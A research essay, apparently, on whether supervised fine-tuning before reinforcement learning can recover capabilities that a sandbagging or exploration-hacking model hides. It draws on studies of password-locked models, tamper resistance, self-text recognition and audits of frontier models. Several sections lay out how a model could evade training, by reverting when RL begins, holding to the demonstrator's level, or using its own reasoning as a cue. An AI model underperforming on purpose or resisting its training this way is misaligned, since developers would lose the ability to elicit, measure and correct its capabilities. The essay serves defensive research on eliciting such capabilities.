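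The argument compares a model trying to resist fine-tuning with a developer trying to make it resistant. The model can affect only its outputs and internal activations. The developer can affect those too, and can also change the training data and procedure and rehearse the fine-tuning that the model is supposed to withstand. Even so, a leading method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) produces models that give way within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Either no resistant weights exist or TAR can't find them. The essay argues that if developers can't find such weights, a model of roughly human ability would probably find it hard too.

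The essay acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison. Developers usually add tamper resistance at the end of training, while a model might acquire its own aims earlier. Current methods may also be poor, so their failure could be weak evidence about what is possible. Deep Ignorance gives much longer-lasting resistance by filtering pretraining data, but the essay doesn't consider data filtering a plausible way for a model with its own aims to arise. A model trained on filtered data also lacks the relevant knowledge, so it isn't hiding a competence that SFT could bring back.

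The experiments on locked models also don't fully support the argument. They involved a few hundred steps, which is not long for a developer who expects resistance but is several times the 10 to 100 steps that Jang and colleagues needed. A developer who saw no improvement after 100 steps and stopped might conclude that the model lacked the ability, when a longer run would have revealed it. The tamper-resistance evidence therefore supports trust in long SFT runs with plenty of data more than trust in one demonstration.

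Two commenters on the essay raised further possibilities. One expects gradient hacking under SFT to be extremely difficult, but suggests that exploration hacking in an earlier RL stage might leave a model in a state that later SFT couldn't easily change. This could matter for developers who alternate between RL and SFT, as DeepSeek did when training R1. The other points to backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Removing a backdoor by SFT might require examples that contain its trigger, which the developer may not know.

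The second possibility is that SFT doesn't affect the habit because the demonstrations never include the circumstances in which the model holds back. This doesn't require the model to influence its own training. Oak kept its habit this way when the researchers trained it on reasoning tasks. Jang and colleagues avoided the problem in the biosecurity experiment by including the tag in half of their demonstrations, which they could do because they had chosen the tag themselves.

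### Habits that experimenters built in

In all these recoveries, experimenters had made the model underperform, usually with a short period of fine-tuning. Such a habit may be easy to remove with more fine-tuning because it is only a small addition to what the model had already learned. A habit that developed over long training might be harder to remove.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models of 18 million parameters. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions, drawn from a set of 32, to four numbers. The weak version replaced half of the functions with ones that did nothing. Some models learned the whole task first and acquired the lock through later SFT, while others learned both together from the beginning. The second kind needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, but the number was still small. More locking data also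 made the first kind harder to unlock. This suggests that a deeper habit would make recovery take more demonstrations but would not prevent it, although the evidence comes from a toy task and models hundreds of times smaller than the others in the study.

Even bad demonstrations weakened some fragile locks. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's own answers, correctness rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. The locked models were already imitating those answers and couldn't have learned to do better from them, so training itself must have disturbed the lock. Training on a few weak answers sometimes led to higher scores than training on many, presumably because the additional answers re-established the imitation.

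The researchers call this effect weak-sample unlocking. It was much smaller than the recovery from good demonstrations and explains only a small part of it. The effect was strongest when they trained for four times as many passes as they used with good demonstrations, and changing how they locked the MMLU model largely removed it. In preliminary results from the toy setting, it appeared only in models locked through SFT, which again suggests that these locks are shallower.

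*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports that the experimenters first tried to train sandbagging into models, but even irrelevant training, such as on chat answers in pirate speech, could undo it. They instead instructed gpt-oss-20b to sandbag on Olympiad problems, which caused a different difficulty.

In one experiment, the instruction to sandbag was absent during training and appeared only in the final test. The experimenters trained the model on requests for deliberately bad code paired with good code, hoping to teach it not to sandbag when told to. As a control, they paired requests for pirate-style comments with ordinary code. Both kinds of training restored performance on the Olympiad problems, so the model had become worse at following instructions in general, as with the other SFT methods, rather than averse to sandbagging in particular. The experimenters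 say the effect wouldn't carry over to a model that sandbags of its own accord, since it would have no instruction to ignore.

Another difference Greenblatt and colleagues raise is that they had trained their models to produce strong answers in response to the password, so SFT only had to make a well-practised behaviour the default. A model that had always hidden an ability might never have practised using it in this way, and might need many more demonstrations.

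The models also had no goal that low scores would serve. Greenblatt thinks the password-locked models probably did not understand that they were sandbagging, but he says they may still be an acceptable analogy. Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be harder to elicit from real sandbaggers than from their models. Jang and colleagues' models do write out reasons for underperforming, but they learned to do so from examples that another model wrote under instruction, so the reasons may be as much a trained habit as the bad answers.

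On tasks the demonstrations cover, a model's reasons for failing probably matter less than these differences suggest. SFT lowers the loss only by making the demonstrator's answers more likely, whatever caused the model's earlier answers. With enough good demonstrations and no gradient hacking, SFT should therefore also restore the performance of a model that holds back for its own reasons. But recovery from one demonstration, or in 10 steps, may depend on the lock being shallow and the strong behaviour being well practised.

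It is harder to predict how far the recovery would spread. A password-locked model gains nothing by continuing to fail on other tasks, and a general shift towards correct answers may be the simplest change that fits the demonstrations. A model that fails on purpose could keep its goal and do well only where training requires it. Taylor and colleagues mention this possibility for tasks that the model recognises as training. But if every failure depends on the same reasoning, such as the belief that a high score would lead to restrictions, training that removes this reasoning on one task might remove it on all of them. The recovery could then spread further than it did in Cedar, whose habit didn't depend on such reasoning.

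## What reinforcement learning can find after the switch

After the warm start in the running example, the model's chance of learning to solve the 30 undemonstrated problems through RL depends on how often its attempts happen to solve one.

### The chance of a better attempt

Let p be the probability that a single attempt is better than anything the demonstrator would produce, for example because it solves a problem the demonstrator can't. If RL samples N attempts per group, all of them fall short with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that a group contains at least one better attempt is therefore

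P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps of 32 groups each, or 32,000 groups in total, with 16 attempts per group.

| Chance per attempt (p) | Chance per group | Groups with a better attempt, out of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9% | about 4,750 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | about 51 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | about 0.5 |

If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, p, of being better, about 60 percent of runs would end without a single better attempt. Larger groups help only in proportion to the number of attempts they use. When p is small, the chance that a group of N attempts contains a better one is roughly N times p, so groups of 64 would raise the expected number of such groups per run from about 0.5 to 2 and take four times as many attempts. A warm start that raised p to 0.01 would raise that number to 4,750 at the original group size.

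These figures assume that p stays the same throughout the run. In practice each success changes it, and so can successes on other problems.

### What one success does

When 1 of 16 attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.87, as in the earlier example, and gives each failure about −0.26. The 15 failures' advantages add up to about −3.87, so the group's advantages sum to zero.

To see how this changes p, imagine a model that can give only one good answer and one bad answer. Let L = log[p / (1 − p)] be the log-odds of the good answer. A small increase in L raises log p at a rate of 1 − p and lowers log(1 − p) at a rate of p. Averaged over the group, the push on L is

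(1/16) · [3.87 · (1 − p) + 15 · 0.26 · p] ≈ 3.87 / 16 ≈ 0.24

The terms in p cancel, so a lucky success moves the log-odds by the same amount however unlikely it was. An evenly divided group, with eight successes, gives a push of 0.5. GRPO weights a rare success heavily, but a group with one success still produces only about half that push.

Each group with a success therefore multiplies the odds by some factor. If the factor were always 1.05, a model starting at p = 0.01 would need roughly 200 groups, or about six training steps, to reach a success rate of 50 percent. A model starting at one in a million would need 62,500 groups on average for its first success, which would raise p to only 1.05 in a million. It would need about 1.3 million groups in total to reach 50 percent, equivalent to 41 runs of the length above.

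In Greenblatt's cascade, this factor would be far larger, but even a very large factor has no effect until the first success.

### Two warm starts with different scores

A warm start should therefore make attempts above the demonstrator's level more likely, which may conflict with raising the average score. Suppose one warm start leaves the model solving the 50 problems the demonstrator can solve every time, and each of the other 30 once in a million attempts. A second warm start leaves it solving the 50 problems in 89 percent of attempts and the other 30 in 1 percent. The first model scores 50 on average and the second about 45.

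If all 100 problems appear equally often in the 32,000 groups, about 9,600 groups cover the 30 problems. On average, the first model should solve the problem in 0.15 of these groups, and the second in about 1,430. A developer who chose between the two by score would pick the first, and RL would probably learn nothing about these problems from it.

A better measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem this is the formula above with N = k. If a developer samples n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, an unbiased estimate is

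pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 1 of 256 attempts is correct, the estimate for pass@64 is 0.25. Two models that score 50 can differ widely on this measure. A model that solves each of 80 problems in five of every eight attempts has a pass@64 of almost exactly 80 percent, while a model that always solves the same 50 and never the others has a pass@64 of 50 percent.

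*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* tested whether pass@64 predicts the outcome of RL. The researchers trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and scored them on seven mathematics tests. In one group of Llama3-8B models, the average score after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in the score after RL. Pass@64 predicted the final ranking of Llama3-8B models much better than the average score did. When the researchers varied the amount of training, the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.95 for pass@64 and 0.75 for the average score. When they varied the choice of demonstrations instead, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.69. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo, they were 0.98 and 0.70.

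Pass@64 can't distinguish between very small probabilities of success. With 256 attempts at each of the 30 problems, a developer would expect less than one success in total if the probability per attempt were 0.0001, and almost none if it were one in a million. Measured pass@64 might be zero in both cases, but the later run would contain about a hundred times as many successes in the first case as in the second.

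### RL on the password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their locked models when nobody supplied good answers but they could mark attempts as right or wrong. They struggled to get PPO working and relied mainly on two simpler methods.

In expert iteration, the model made one attempt at each of 640 problems. The researchers kept the best 64 attempts, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this 50 times. If the model solves 1 percent of the problems, about six of the 64 kept attempts are correct and the rest are random failures. The share of correct attempts is still about ten times higher than in the original sample, so the next round should go better. If no attempt is correct, the model trains on 64 of its own failures, chosen at random. The whole procedure uses 32,000 attempts, so if the model's chance of solving a problem were one in a million,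 it would most likely never succeed.

The other method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one. In the iterated version, the model gave two answers to each of 1,100 problems, trained on the pairs with different scores, and repeated this for 12 rounds. At a 1 percent success rate, about 22 pairs per round would have different scores.

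Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on critiques of code, provided the locked model's initial answers were good enough. They did worse on mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which rarely solves MATH problems. In a more extreme test, the researchers locked models to produce random tokens drawn from a fixed distribution. As they expected, RL could not find good behavior to reinforce. All these models could perform well with the password, so the differences came from how often they produced good answers without it.

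Partial credit can make up for some of the missing successes, because 16 failures receive different rewards if some are closer to correct than others. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on programming and critiques. Learning became somewhat faster, but overall results changed little. On programming, where GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the answers, correctness eventually fell because the highest-graded programs weren't always correct.

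### A short warm start before RL

One experiment in the same study closely follows the sequence in the running example. Greenblatt and colleagues took models locked to imitate Pythia-1B and fine-tuned them on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is better than Pythia-1B but worse than the locked models with their password. Then they ran RL. They found that fine-tuning first helped a lot, often leading to high scores in fewer steps than RL alone.

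They also found that a developer should stop SFT earlier than the model's score on held-out problems would suggest, because more SFT could raise that score while making the model a worse starting point for RL.

Greenblatt thought a few middling demonstrations might help by leading the model to give some weight to answers better than the demonstrator's, even if its average score barely changed. RL could then reinforce those answers quickly. In his later notes for Redwood Research, he calls the results "inconclusive" but says a small amount of this training does seem to improve performance.

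The experiment supports using a short warm start but doesn't establish why it works. The demonstrations may have weakened the habit of underperforming, as Greenblatt hoped. Or they may only have brought the model closer to Pythia-7B, which solves more problems than Pythia-1B and so gives RL more successes to reinforce. The second explanation could by itself account for much of the gain on mathematics, where RL had so few successes. The first would matter more for the 30 undemonstrated problems, since the demonstrator never solves them.

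### Why more SFT can leave less to find

The SFT loss is one reason to stop SFT early. Suppose that after a short warm start, 1 percent of the model's answers are better than any the demonstrator would give, and the other 99 percent match the demonstrator's answers in the right proportions. The model's average loss is −log(0.99), or about 0.01, above the minimum. Further SFT can remove this 0.01 only by making the better answers rarer.

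If SFT reduces better attempts to one in a million, the average score falls by at most one percentage point, which a developer might not notice on a test of a few hundred problems. But in the 32,000-group run, the expected number of groups with a better attempt falls from about 4,750 to 0.5.

If a model is holding back, SFT could therefore first raise the chance of better answers and then lower it. The early steps move the model away from deliberately poor answers, and the later ones fit it more closely to the demonstrator. This would explain why the best time to switch comes before the score stops rising, although Greenblatt and colleagues did not test this.

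Studies of ordinary models have found that the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for starting RL is often an early one. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate screens, started RL from models that had made between one and five passes through the demonstrations. The model with one pass had lower rewards at first but learned faster and levelled off at the highest reward. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematical problems in wireless communication, RL from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably worse results than RL from an earlier one. During SFT, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71, while the training loss ended at about 0.36. The researchers think the model's answers had become too concentrated on the patterns in the demonstrations.

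*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found a similar pattern in Mistral-NeMo. The model's score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes over the same data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. SFT greatly improved Qwen3-4B's score before RL but left it with a worse score after RL. Still, in most experiments, two passes over half of the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. A rising loss on held-out demonstrations was a useful warning that a model had trained for too long.

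Researchers often describe this loss of variety as a fall in the entropy of the model's answers. *Towards Robust Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) explains that too much SFT makes a model's attempts nearly identical, which weakens the GRPO signal. According to *Light-IF* (2025), SFT reduces entropy even on prompts outside the training data, and this harms later RL. To counter this, its method trains on only some of the tokens in each demonstration. It favours tokens to which the model assigns low probability and gives lower priority to those where the model's predictions are uncertain, so that they stay uncertain.

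*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests another modified form of SFT on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Models trained this way before RL kept higher entropy during RL. They improved slowly at first, then overtook models that had received ordinary SFT.

Higher entropy is useful only if some of the extra variety is good. The models locked to random tokens had plenty of variety, but RL could not use it to improve them. A developer who wants to protect the 30 problems in the example would do better to count successes on hard problems than to measure how different the attempts are.

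### A penalty for leaving the SFT model behind

Even after RL finds a better answer, it may not be free to make that answer common. Many RL recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model at the switch. With p now standing for the current model's probabilities and p_SFT for those at the switch, RL maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_SFT)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence becomes large when the current model often gives answers that the SFT model would hardly ever give. The probabilities that maximise this expression are

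p*(y | x) = p_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes them add up to 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the best policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). The table shows how often the model would be right after RL had reached this optimum.

| Penalty strength (β) | SFT model right 1% of the time | SFT model right once in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
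| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

With β at 0.1, a solution that SFT had left with a probability of one in a million would stay rare even if RL found it and could reinforce it indefinitely. The same penalty hardly affects a solution that began at 1 percent. SFT that narrows the model towards the demonstrator can therefore make better answers harder to find and increase the penalty for adopting them.

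The KL penalty also matters when RL finds nothing. Jang and colleagues point out that if all the attempts in a group are identical, only this penalty remains in the GRPO objective. If training on other problems has shifted the model's answers to the current problem, the penalty pulls them back towards the SFT model's answers, which resemble the demonstrator's.

Developers can weaken or remove this anchor. In this calculation, a β of 0.01 makes it barely affect where RL ends up. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* set the penalty to zero and still found that too much SFT led to worse results after RL. The anchor can't have caused those results, so removing it doesn't solve narrow sampling.

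### When a better SFT score does help

Stopping SFT too early may leave a model without the skills that RL builds on. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started RL from checkpoints taken after 1,000 to 4,000 steps of SFT, on a task that required combining simpler skills. After 1,000 steps, the model hadn't yet learned the necessary reasoning patterns. By 2,000 steps, the potential gain from RL had increased sharply, although the SFT score had risen only moderately. Longer SFT didn't remove this potential, contrary to the pattern in the screen-navigation and wireless experiments.

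Some apparent evidence against SFT came from faulty software. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found bugs in a training framework that had lowered the SFT scores in earlier comparisons, which had favoured methods that combine SFT and RL in one stage. With the bugs fixed, SFT alone averaged 52.2 on the main mathematics tests and SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0, compared with 53.2 for the best combined method. When the SFT stage had worked correctly, RL also started from a higher reward and ended with a higher score.

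This is consistent with *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, because SFT scores can improve for different reasons. Fixing a bug lets the model learn more from the demonstrations, while repeating the same examples many times may raise the score by making the model copy them more exactly. A developer can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

SFT can also broaden what a model explores. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites one study in which demonstrations from stronger models did this, and another in which SFT increased the number of correct trajectories. But a stronger demonstrator can supply methods the model has never used. In the running example, the demonstrator is weaker than the model, so there is less reason to expect the same effect on the 30 problems. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports conflicting results on whether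 SFT helps later RL. Some of the studies it covers find that early SFT checkpoints are better starting points for RL than later ones.

The value of a warm start depends heavily on how often the model succeeds before fine-tuning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of competition problems before RL. If all the problems had been equally hard, about 93 percent of groups of 16 attempts would have contained a success, so RL had enough successes to reinforce without a warm start. Even so, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, attributes the dominance of SFT followed by RL to DeepSeek's later results with a warm start.

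Successes are much rarer for agents that must search the web over many steps. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reports that in one such project, WebSailor, a model with a modest warm start reached a much higher final score than one that began with RL. About half of the papers compared in the survey skipped the warm start for simplicity, and the survey describes the best length for a warm start as an open question.

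### Recovering from bad demonstrations

If RL can start from occasional successes, the demonstrations may not need to be correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on deliberately damaged solutions to school mathematics problems. They used six kinds of error, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, and varied where the error appeared, how many solutions contained one, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 versions of the training data, including an undamaged one. They then ran GRPO on the model trained on each version.

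The table gives the share of test questions that a model answered correctly at least once in two attempts. The figure for fully damaged solutions after SFT is an average over the different kinds of damage.

| Demonstrations | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Damaged solutions only | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight short traces with wrong sums | not listed | 69.30% |
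| None | no SFT | 35.00% |

Even the worst of the 361 starting points ended within 1.83 points of the undamaged one. The scores before and after RL had almost no correlation.

Very few successes may be enough for RL. One model's SFT score was 43.57 points below the undamaged model's, which leaves about 0.04 percent, or roughly one correct answer in 5,000 attempts. RL used 40,000 steps with eight attempts at each, so it would have sampled around 60 correct answers even if the success rate had never risen. The model may also have been more capable than its score suggested. Some of the damaged data paired correct reasoning with a wrong final answer, and a model that learned this pattern would fail nearly every question while still doing the mathematics.

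The most surprising result came from a model trained on eight short traces, each containing a simple addition question with a wrong sum, set out in the required format. After RL, this model beat the one trained on thousands of correct human-written solutions by almost nine points. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly taught the format, while RL found the reasoning that produced right answers. Perhaps the long course of SFT also tied the model to the human solutions, while eight examples left more of its own methods in place.

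The gap may be less reliable than the general pattern. Eight traces with correct sums led to only 60.93 percent after RL, and there is no obvious reason why correct sums should be worse. The study also covers only one small model and one set of easy problems, and the base model could already solve about 22 percent of them in a single attempt.

For the running example, these results suggest that RL could recover from a mediocre warm start and perform well beyond the demonstrator's level, as long as some correct answers to the 30 problems appear. The models in the ordinary SFT-then-RL experiments produced such answers because nothing led them to avoid success. A model that holds back could make correct answers far rarer than one in 5,000 while still varying its attempts. Jang and colleagues found that their coding model wrote more varied programs after locking than before, yet its most firmly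 locked version still resisted RL.

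## Whether a model can treat the two stages differently

SFT restored the performance of the same locked models that resisted RL. For exploration hacking to return when training switches to RL, some of the tendency to hold back has to survive SFT and affect the model's own attempts. The model could imitate the demonstrator during SFT, then revert when it detects that its own attempts are being scored. Or it could accept the demonstrator's level as a new baseline and avoid doing better in either stage.

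### Reverting at the switch

In the running example, a model that reverts goes from solving 50 problems back to solving 20. To revert, it needs a cue that distinguishes RL from SFT, and it has to react to that cue in nearly every attempt.

During SFT, the model predicts the demonstrator's tokens instead of writing its own. If it already predicts them well whenever it recognises a demonstration, the loss is low and the updates are small, so its behaviour elsewhere mostly stays the same. If it predicts them badly, gradient descent changes whatever lowers the loss most easily. That might be the whole habit of holding back, or only the way the model continues other people's text.

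SFT constrains the model's own answers more than this suggests. The first token of an answer depends only on the prompt, so if both stages use the same prompts, SFT directly trains the first token that the model will produce in RL. If the model has learned the demonstrator's probabilities for that token, its second token also follows text that the demonstrator could have written, and the same applies to each later token as long as the model keeps matching the demonstrator. A perfect imitator would therefore never produce text that it could recognise as its own rather than the demonstrator's.

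For an imperfect imitator, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the damage. With the same prompt in both stages,

|model's success rate − demonstrator's success rate| ≤ √(KL(q ‖ p) / 2)

where the KL divergence covers the whole answer. If it is 0.02, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. But a divergence of only 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over a 300-token answer, and the bound then exceeds 100 percent and rules nothing out. A model could start a long answer like the demonstrator and still go wrong later.

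The model scores 50 on the test after SFT, where it generates its own answers. If it reverted whenever it read its own text, it would score 20 instead, and the developer would conclude that SFT had failed. To score 50 on the test and then drop to 20 in RL, the model has to distinguish RL from an ordinary test, which is harder than distinguishing its own text from a demonstrator's.

### Stopping at a new floor

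A model that stops at the demonstrator's level behaves the same way in both stages, solving the demonstrator's 50 problems and failing the other 30, so it doesn't need a cue that training has switched from SFT to RL. SFT doesn't correct this behavior because no demonstration contains a better answer.

A model would have difficulty identifying the problems the demonstrator would have failed and consistently avoiding solving them. The cascade and floor arguments differ on whether a model can identify these problems from the problem alone. Even a model that identifies them perfectly must almost never solve one. In the earlier run of 32,000 groups, the model makes about 153,600 attempts at the 30 undemonstrated problems. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing the run without solving any, it must solve them less than about once in 1.5 million attempts.

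A reverting model doesn't need to know the demonstrator's level, because it can hold back wherever it sees the cue. But its reward falls sharply when RL begins, which a developer is likely to notice. A model that stops at the floor shows no such drop, since its reward starts at 50 and stays there.

### What changes between the stages

Several things can differ between SFT and RL, and each could serve as a cue.

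| Possible cue | During SFT | During RL |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Often a plain question | May include instructions that the scoring procedure needs |
| Earlier text in the answer | The demonstrator's | The model's own |
| Reasoning | The demonstrator's, or none | The model's own |
| Task mix | Tasks that someone can demonstrate | Tasks that someone can mark, including harder ones |
| Tools | Recorded calls and results | Live calls, with results that depend on the model's choices |

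A developer can use the same prompt format in both stages and mix the tasks. The difference in authorship is harder to remove, because the point of a demonstrator is to supply text the model wouldn't have written.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model might detect training from easily checked answers or from text in its context that it didn't write. Easily checked answers wouldn't help it tell the two stages apart, because RL also uses tasks that have them. A model that performed well on all such tasks would therefore perform well on them in RL too. But if the model can recognise its own text, it could tell the stages apart by whether it wrote the text in its context.

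### Recognising its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models react differently to their own text even when not asked about it. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) as it read every model's answers. Each model was most certain when reading its own answers. The difference in entropy was close to zero for models of about 2 billion parameters, but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

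They also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The difference was essentially absent before SFT and appeared afterward, but only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. DPO extended it to text elsewhere, and RL widened the difference. A warm start might therefore help create the ability that a reverting model would need, even though SFT uses text written in advance.

Part of the explanation is that the model tracks how surprising each incoming token is given its own predictions, and another writer's tokens are more often surprising. This cue should fade during SFT, because lowering the loss makes the demonstrator's tokens less surprising. Models use a different mechanism to report explicitly that someone else wrote part of their answer, and it operates only when the question comes up. A difference in certainty therefore doesn't establish that the model can plan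 using information about who wrote the text.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice and resist text inserted into their answers. They began with 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice.

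When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on their location. It never misidentified its own text as inserted. With the most helpful prompts, it identified 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning. It also often returned to its original preference without reporting anything unusual. With inserted reasoning, it moved away from the inserted position 48.6 percent of the time. Across models, identifying an insertion was almost uncorrelated with resisting it. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their own choice.

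Superficial features can also reveal the source. In transcripts of programming tasks, the software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that it hadn't written those messages. Removing the tags substantially changed the results.

A model that missed 65 percent of demonstrations would be a poor reverter, because it would hold back on those demonstrations and SFT would correct it, either weakening the habit or teaching it to recognise the demonstrator better. The model made no mistakes about its own text, which looks more useful for holding back in RL. But a test on a few hundred questions can miss an error rate close to 1 percent. If the model mistook its own text for a demonstration that often and then solved the problem, RL would have plenty of successes to reinforce.

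### Training without the model's reasoning

The most obvious cue for a reasoning model is its own reasoning. When a developer can't imitate that reasoning, one option is to leave it empty and train only on the demonstrator's answer. The loss is then

loss(x, y) = − Σ_t log p(y_t | x, ∅, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where ∅ stands for the empty reasoning. In RL, the model first samples reasoning z from p(z | x), then an answer from p(y | x, z). Neither probability appears in the SFT loss when z isn't empty. SFT can still affect both, because the same weights produce them, but it doesn't train them directly.

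A model that decides in its reasoning whether to sandbag can't make that decision when its reasoning is empty, so it might answer well throughout SFT and start sandbagging again once it can reason. The experimenters who trained gpt-oss-20b on answers from gpt-4.1-nano acknowledge this weakness in the method they found most promising. They also tried to build a model that behaved well with empty reasoning and sandbagged with full reasoning, but SFT with empty reasoning on another model's answers still removed the sandbagging. They don't consider this proof that a model couldn't keep treating the two cases differently.

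### Matching and differing conditions

The same experimenters varied whether the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) matched between training and testing. In the matching condition, the system prompt included an instruction to sandbag on Olympiad mathematics during both. In the differing condition, training used an ordinary system prompt, and the instruction to sandbag appeared only in the test. None of the SFT data in the table came from Olympiad problems.

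| SFT data | Instruction in training and test | Instruction only in test |
|---|---|---|
| Programming solutions | Restored much of the performance | Failed |
| Chat answers in pirate speech | Restored much of the performance | Failed |
| Good code paired with requests for bad code | Not reported | Restored much of the performance |
| Ordinary code paired with requests for pirate-style comments | Not reported | Restored much of the performance |

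The failures show that practice at doing other tasks well didn't prevent the model from underperforming when given a new cue to do so. A developer would fear the same behavior from a model that distinguishes training from other situations.

But the experimenters discount the successes because they came from the trained models following instructions less well in general. The models also became worse at following harmless instructions, such as one to include ten asterisks in a row.

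The failures are also weaker evidence than they first seem. In the differing condition, the model first saw the instruction to sandbag in the test, so it only had to keep its ordinary ability to follow instructions through SFT. A reverting model would need to keep its own inclination to hold back while training pushed it to produce good answers. The experiment also ended with a test, so it doesn't show whether the underperformance would have lasted through RL.

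### How often frontier models act on what they know

Reverting also requires a model to have the goal of influencing its training and to act on that goal. Jang and colleagues audited frontier models that had not been trained to exploration hack, giving them three levels of information. At the lowest level, they told the models that they were in RL and that updates would reinforce correct answers. The middle level added that the models controlled their own exploration and should think about the implications. The highest level added an explicit suggestion to underperform.

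Three versions of the audit put this information in the system prompt. Two used tests of hazardous knowledge: WMDP, which covers several fields, and VCT, which covers virology. In the third, models read a description of themselves as opponents of AI safety measures, then chose among four programs for detecting harmful content. A fourth version used VCT again, but the models had to discover the information by reading files. A separate model judged from the reasoning in each response whether the tested model had underperformed to avoid an update.

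| Setting | Least information | More information | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| VCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Choosing a program | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| VCT with information in files | 17.9% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

Models also underperformed for other reasons. When they had the most information, their average accuracy on WMDP fell by 14.6 percentage points, although the judge classified only 7.1 percent of responses as exploration hacking. More often, the models held back because they considered the content harmful, and would probably have done so without any mention of training.

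Results at the highest level of information are a poor guide to what models do unprompted, because the information itself suggests underperforming. Some models were also clearly playing a role. When Jang and colleagues used a longer description of the model's supposed views in the task of choosing a program, the rate at the highest level fell from 13.8 to 4.0 percent, probably because more models rejected the premise.

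The results with files are more worrying because the rate was high even with the least information, at 17.9 percent (43 of 240 trials, with 20 trials for each of twelve models). One model accounted for 16 of the 43, and the rate among the other eleven was about 12 percent.

Jang and colleagues attribute the limited exploration hacking to a low propensity to act, because many models reasoned about how training would affect them but still answered normally. For example, when given the most information, one model read the files in 13 of 20 trials and reasoned strategically in nine, but acted on this reasoning in only one. The explanation holds better on average than for every model, since one model exploration hacked in 80 percent of trials when given the least information. Anyone relying on a low propensity to act would therefore have to check each new model.

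The audit did not update any weights, so it couldn't show whether a model would follow its plan through hundreds of updates, which is much harder than following it for one answer. In a separate test on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing efficient code for graphics processors, Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to underperform and then ran RL. The model returned to its normal performance within 100 steps, while a version trained to underperform kept doing so for over 500.

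### Keeping a boundary through many updates

The main objection to both routes is that a model uses the same weights on both sides of any boundary. RL updates on permitted problems also change how the model handles the ones it means to fail, and it has no separate copy of its strategy to restore.

A small effect from training on other tasks could be enough. Suppose the model solves each of the 30 problems once in a million attempts, and 6,400 of the run's 32,000 groups come from other tasks and contain both successes and failures. If each of those groups multiplied the odds of solving the 30 problems by 1.0014, the success rate would reach about 1 percent by the end of the run. In the earlier example, a success multiplied the odds on its own problem by 1.05, so only about 3 percent of that effect would need to spread to the 30 problems.

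The reply assumes that the model has other things to learn. If it trained only on the 100 problems, always solving the demonstrator's 50 and always failing the rest, the boundary could last because no reward signal would change the weights. A mixed run with many half-learned tasks would keep changing the weights, which would make the boundary much more likely to erode.

Spillover can also fail to help. Jang and colleagues ran RL on their biosecurity model with and without the evaluation tag in the prompt. In both cases, RL rewarded correct answers and the model learned to use its search tool more often, but its accuracy rose on questions without the tag and fell on questions with it. The model kept two separate policies despite using the same weights for both, but it had an explicit tag to go by, and the researchers had trained it on examples of how to respond.

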